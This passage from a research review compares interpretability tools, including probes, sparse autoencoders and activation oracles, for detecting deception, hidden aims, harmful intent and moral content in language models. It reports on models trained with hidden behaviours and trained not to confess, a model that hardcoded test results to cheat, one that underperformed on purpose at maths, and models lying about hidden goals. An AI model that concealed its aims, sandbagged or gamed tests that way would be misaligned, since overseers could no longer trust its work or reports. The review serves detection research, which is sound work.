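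Other controls require labels that may not exist. Yoo and Skapars' best way of selecting directions needs examples of the new kind of deception, and Natarajan and colleagues' matched probes require us to know which kind of deception to expect. Researchers can verify a model organism's belief only if they have another way to detect it.

Training on both honest and deceptive contexts is a partial exception. Jayabahu notes that it needs labelled deceptive examples, which nobody has for a model that hasn't been caught deceiving. But the label in the game was the secret bit, not the model's intent. For any question with a computable answer, a program can label examples with the correct answer even when we don't know whether the model is trying to deceive.

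The probe would then have to work on questions that no program can answer, and a probe can fail after even a small change of task. When Jayabahu took a probe trained on bits stated in the prompt and applied it to bits that the model had to infer, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one Gemma model. Probes trained on the inferred bits reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24 of that model, but a program had computed the labels for those bits too.

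## Do dictionaries and other tools carry over to hidden aims and moral judgement?

On chess and Othello, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features recovered much of the board but did worse than linear probes. Researchers have since compared SAEs and probes on concepts that people label. They have also tested SAEs and newer tools on models with hidden aims, where the investigator doesn't know in advance what to look for.

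### SAEs on concepts that people label

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and saved the activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they

1. converted each activation into feature strengths with a public SAE,
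2. compared each feature's average strength on positive and negative examples,
3. kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and
4. trained a linear classifier on those features alone.

If a few features capture a concept, a probe that uses only those features should be less likely to learn irrelevant cues. Kantamneni and colleagues expected such probes to help most when training data are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differ from the training texts.

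To measure the benefit fairly, they imagined someone who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. They scored this person's choices with five ordinary methods available, then again with SAE probes added. When training data were plentiful and balanced, the SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average test score. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with 2 to 1,024 training examples, or with 5 to 95 per cent of them positive. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than an ordinary linear probe in a direct comparison.

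On eight tasks with altered test texts, SAE probes often did worse than the linear probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated the phrase into French, because it never fired on the French phrase. Its automated description was "mentions of living rooms", which fits the English examples but overstates what the feature detects.

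Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's highest strength over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent once the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to use.

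The features were more useful for finding mistakes in the data. One feature fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with the dataset's labels on 25 per cent of sentences. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote better than a linear probe trained on the original labels did. The researchers could also find such errors by inspecting the linear probe's mistakes, so finding them didn't require an SAE. But human labels can be wrong, unlike the exact labels a program computes for a board, so a tool that agrees with them less may be the better one.

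### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for a concept that matters more for safety. They wanted to detect harmful requests, even those containing a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The final test used different datasets, and two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that didn't appear in training.

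A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out prompts of the kind it was trained on and about 0.999 on new kinds. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. Probes using about 20 SAE features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Some of the relevant information was missing from the SAE. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. They suggest other possible causes, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may represent misleading cues just as well as the real ones.

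The SAE also contributed to the linear probe's success. A feature for question marks separated the harmful and harmless prompts so well that the researchers noticed that only the harmless prompts in an early version of the data included questions. They removed this and other differences in formatting, which also stopped the linear probe from using them. Other cues may remain because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, but the new datasets and jailbreaks make it less likely that such cues explain the whole score.

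Linear probes did best, followed by groups of features and then single features, the same order as on the boards. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear probe is trained on labels for the variable it has to detect, which gives it an advantage on any variable. It is more informative that the probes kept this advantage on unfamiliar prompts, where the DeepMind team had expected SAEs to do better. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority, though it still considers SAEs useful for exploring data and unexplained behaviour.

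### Auditing games

We have to know what we are looking for to use a probe, which we don't when a model's aim is hidden. Researchers therefore test tools with auditing games, in which one group trains a behaviour into a model and an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour tries to identify it. A tool's value is the investigator's success rate with it minus the success rate without it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which teams of human investigators looked for a model's hidden aim, which was to please the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. SAEs were among the tools the teams could use, but four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

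Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B for it to investigate. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour through either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by showing it good replies alone or by penalising confessions as well. These choices give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

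The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model. In each test it also received one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. A language model counted the run as a success if any of the ten described the behaviour. These are success rates over all the models:

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's turn | 53.2% |
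| Many forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second to fourth rows, another language model wrote the texts and prompts. These three tools were the best overall, though none of them needs access to activations.

The five tools that read or change activations were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an activation from an earlier layer, to see which tokens it favours there. Whether these tools helped depended on the training:

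| Behaviour taught through | Training against confessions | Average change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good replies only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Good replies only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

Results varied widely between tools, which the averages don't show. Steering towards honesty consistently made results worse, partly because models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering each beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

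Results were sometimes much better in individual cases. Without extra tools, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs on a model taught through documents to criticise AI regulation. It succeeded in 8 runs with SAEs, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about specific laws. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the best tools that don't use activations.

A tool can also find relevant evidence without leading to a correct answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigating agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Such a feature could have scored well in a board-game test, but the score in an auditing game also depends on how well the investigator uses it. Sheshadri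 and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as agents improve, and the agent here, Haiku 4.5, was a small model.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

The designers of an auditing game know the model's behaviour but not how the model stores it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training three harmless habits into small models: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted them until the habit appeared about equally often, with nearly all versions within six percentage points of a reference version.

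Despite this matching, the success of activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it varied widely with the training method. No training method made every habit easiest to find with every tool. But habits were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were usually much harder still in a second model that had learned them by imitating the first. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

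Even a hidden aim with an exact label doesn't avoid this problem. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined Pando, a set of models that is the closest equivalent to a board among these tests. Each model learned a secret rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car with certain attributes. The rule is a decision tree with up to four levels, so a program can compute the right answer for any case. An agent uses examples and a tool's output to infer the rule, and is scored on how well it predicts the model's decisions on new cases.

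The published models had learned to answer with a single word, and this training had damaged their other abilities. Their score for ordinary conversation was 86 per cent of the original model's. Wang and colleagues trained new versions of 80 of them with the same rules, using a method that compares better and worse answers. This restored much of the lost ability. They then ran nine tools on both versions. The logit lens's recovery of the rule tended to improve most in the models whose general knowledge and conversation had also improved most. Changes in the measures of general quality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logit lens's improvement.

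This is a correlation, so something other than the repaired abilities may have made the rule easier to read. But the tool's score changed even though the rule and its labels were the same in both versions. A ranking of tools based on the published models alone would therefore have partly reflected the side effects of one training method.

### Asking a model about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers run the model on a prompt and save some activations. They then give the oracle a question along with a row of placeholder tokens, and add one saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

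h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Rescaling v to the same length as h keeps the added vector at a suitable size. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about the instructions a model had received, and others were classification questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle received up to 20 activations from a passage and had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after them. This task needs no human labels, because the passage contains the answer. In one comparison that held the number of examples at 400,000, devoting 60 per cent of them to this task improved most results. So training on automatically labelled text helped the oracle with questions that no program had labelled.

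The main tests used models whose secrets did not appear in the readable text of the prompt. Some gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word only 21 per cent of the time, but the best earlier method that used the model's internals managed only 4 per cent. For models that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracle never learned to express uncertainty, so its answers don't show when it is guessing.

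An oracle can also answer correctly without using any information about the model's aims. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, much as a powerful probe can count brackets itself. Testing oracles on secrets that don't appear in the text reduces this risk.

*Telling FIBS* tests the oracle on eight models that lied about hidden goals. The oracle's AUROC for separating these lies from honest answers ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. But when the threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of honest answers, the oracle detected 18 of 282 lies (6 per cent) by a model trained to underperform at maths. For the other seven models, it detected between 13 and 99 per cent of lies.

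If an oracle doesn't mention a secret, the secret may still be in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of oracles fine-tuned to have blind spots for particular concepts, also uses probes and the logit lens to check for the secret word. It records the probability that the oracle gives to the correct word even when it answers with a different one. These measurements help show whether the secret is absent from the activations or the oracle is failing to report it.

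### Scoring explanations by experiment

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) proposes a test that uses strange behaviour found in ordinary use, rather than behaviour trained into a model. The test scores an explanation by whether it helps predict what happens when the prompt changes.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B read a short program in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The first parameter was named `max` and the second `min`, and Gemma wrongly described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The explanation that the names cause the mistake correctly predicts this drop.

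An AI agent ran thousands of such investigations, each of which produced claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. The researchers labelled a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they left out the cases in between. Because the labels come from measurements, they don't depend on whether anyone finds an explanation convincing, although a language model judges whether each reply shows the behaviour.

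They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which of these claims were true. It always had the original conversation, and in some tests it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which produce a written description of an activation. None of them helped: for 1,294 claims about Gemma, AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting the researchers tried, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Other predictors and a second target model gave the same overall result. Adam Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles and the SAE tests on board games, so he had no obvious reason to doubt the tools.

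The tools often identified both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but the written descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think this may explain why the same tools do better in auditing games. A behaviour added by narrow training can show up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as "moon" in a conversation that never mentions it, so an investigator can succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place. Something in the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour, so the cause doesn't look out of place. Success on implanted behaviours may therefore not carry over to natural ones.

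The tools may have had little to add in this test, because the predictor already had the whole conversation, and nobody knows what the best possible score would be. The researchers also excluded steering and activation patching, since changing the activations comes close to running the experiment itself. The result doesn't cover these interventions, which were the most informative ones for brackets and line breaks.

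Some people defend such tools as a source of ideas that other methods can check. To test this, the researchers took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. This weakens the defence, but the test covered only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

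### When a known positive scores no better than chance

Moral judgement lacks even an implanted behaviour to find. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a study of whether models use moral content when they decide to refuse a request. One method was to find three directions associated with moral content and measure how much of the direction for refusal lies within the space they span. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span this space, the score for a direction v is

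p = ‖Uᵀv‖ / ‖v‖

The score is 1 if v lies entirely within the moral space and 0 if v is perpendicular to that space. A low score for refusal might suggest that refusal has little to do with moral content.

Before drawing that conclusion, we should check that the method can recognise a known moral direction. Reblitz-Richardson left out known moral directions one at a time and scored each against the space spanned by the rest. In OLMo-3-7B, at the last token before the model's reply, the left-out directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while 95 per cent of random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations scored below 0.557. The known moral directions didn't stand out from random ones, so a low score for refusal at this token could not show that moral content was absent.

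The reason is that activations at this token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over d directions, the ratio is d. If one direction has nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1. At this token it was 14.7, compared with 40 or more among the tokens of the request. A random direction in d dimensions typically has a score of about √(3/d) against a three-dimensional space. With d = 4,096 that is 0.03, so a score of 0.45 would be striking. With d = 14.7 it is √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45, which is what the known moral directions scored.

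Reblitz-Richardson says the known directions scored below random ones. This slightly overstates the result, because only the top 5 per cent of random directions reach 0.557. The known directions scored about as high as a typical random one, so the test is still useless at this token.

Researchers can use positive controls to check whether a low score is informative. They would first score random directions, then known moral directions, and only then the direction they want to study. If the known directions score clearly above the random ones, a low score for the new direction is informative. If not, they need another token or another method. For a computed variable, a program can supply as many known cases as we like, but the known moral cases come from datasets that people compiled. They can therefore show whether the method detects that kind of moral content, but not whether it detects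 a correct moral judgement.

The random directions can also score too high. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounts for 59 per cent of the variance. Nearly all random directions line up with it, and their 95th-percentile score rose to 0.92. The main remedy is to rescale every dimension to the same variance. Reblitz-Richardson also recommends calculating in advance whether an experiment could detect the expected effect, and stating whether a measurement comes before or after the layer at which the model's answer is settled.

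The same caution applies to Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the directions for refusing and for making a moral judgement are actively separated in OLMo. Their cosine similarity was only 0.10, while 95 per cent of random pairs were below 0.41. But if the random similarities are roughly normally distributed, more than a third of random pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular, so the low similarity could easily be due to chance.

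All of this evidence comes from one research programme with four models, and Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each type of failure on only one or two of them. In GPT-OSS-20B, the known directions stood out even though the activations varied in few directions, so a low participation ratio alone doesn't rule out a token. The arithmetic behind the OLMo failure is general, but nobody outside the programme has yet tested how often such failures occur.

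### Has anyone compared the rankings?

No published study appears to have ranked interpretability tools on computable variables and then checked whether the ranking holds for deception, hidden aims or moral judgement. Barez and colleagues list shared benchmarks with ground truth among the field's open problems. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest repeating their comparison on models trained on board games, which would provide the half of such a study that covers computable variables.

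There is only fragmentary evidence so far on whether tool rankings carry over. Linear probes beat SAE features on boards, on most human-labelled tasks and on harmful intent, but a ranking of only two tools would carry over from one task to another half the time by chance. The evidence from comparing SAE designs is less clear. Matryoshka SAEs were the best at recovering planted features, but when Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs on human-labelled concepts, newer ones, including Matryoshka SAEs, seemed to do slightly better, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. Activation oracles did better than SAEs in AuditBench, but that study didn't test either on a computed variable.

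A direct test would need more than three tools, because two unrelated rankings of three tools would still match exactly one time in six. With five tools, the chance falls to one in 120. The test would also need hidden aims that researchers had trained into models in several ways. In AuditBench and the experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, the training method changed which tools worked, so a ranking from one model may not hold for a model trained another way, even if the hidden aim is the same.
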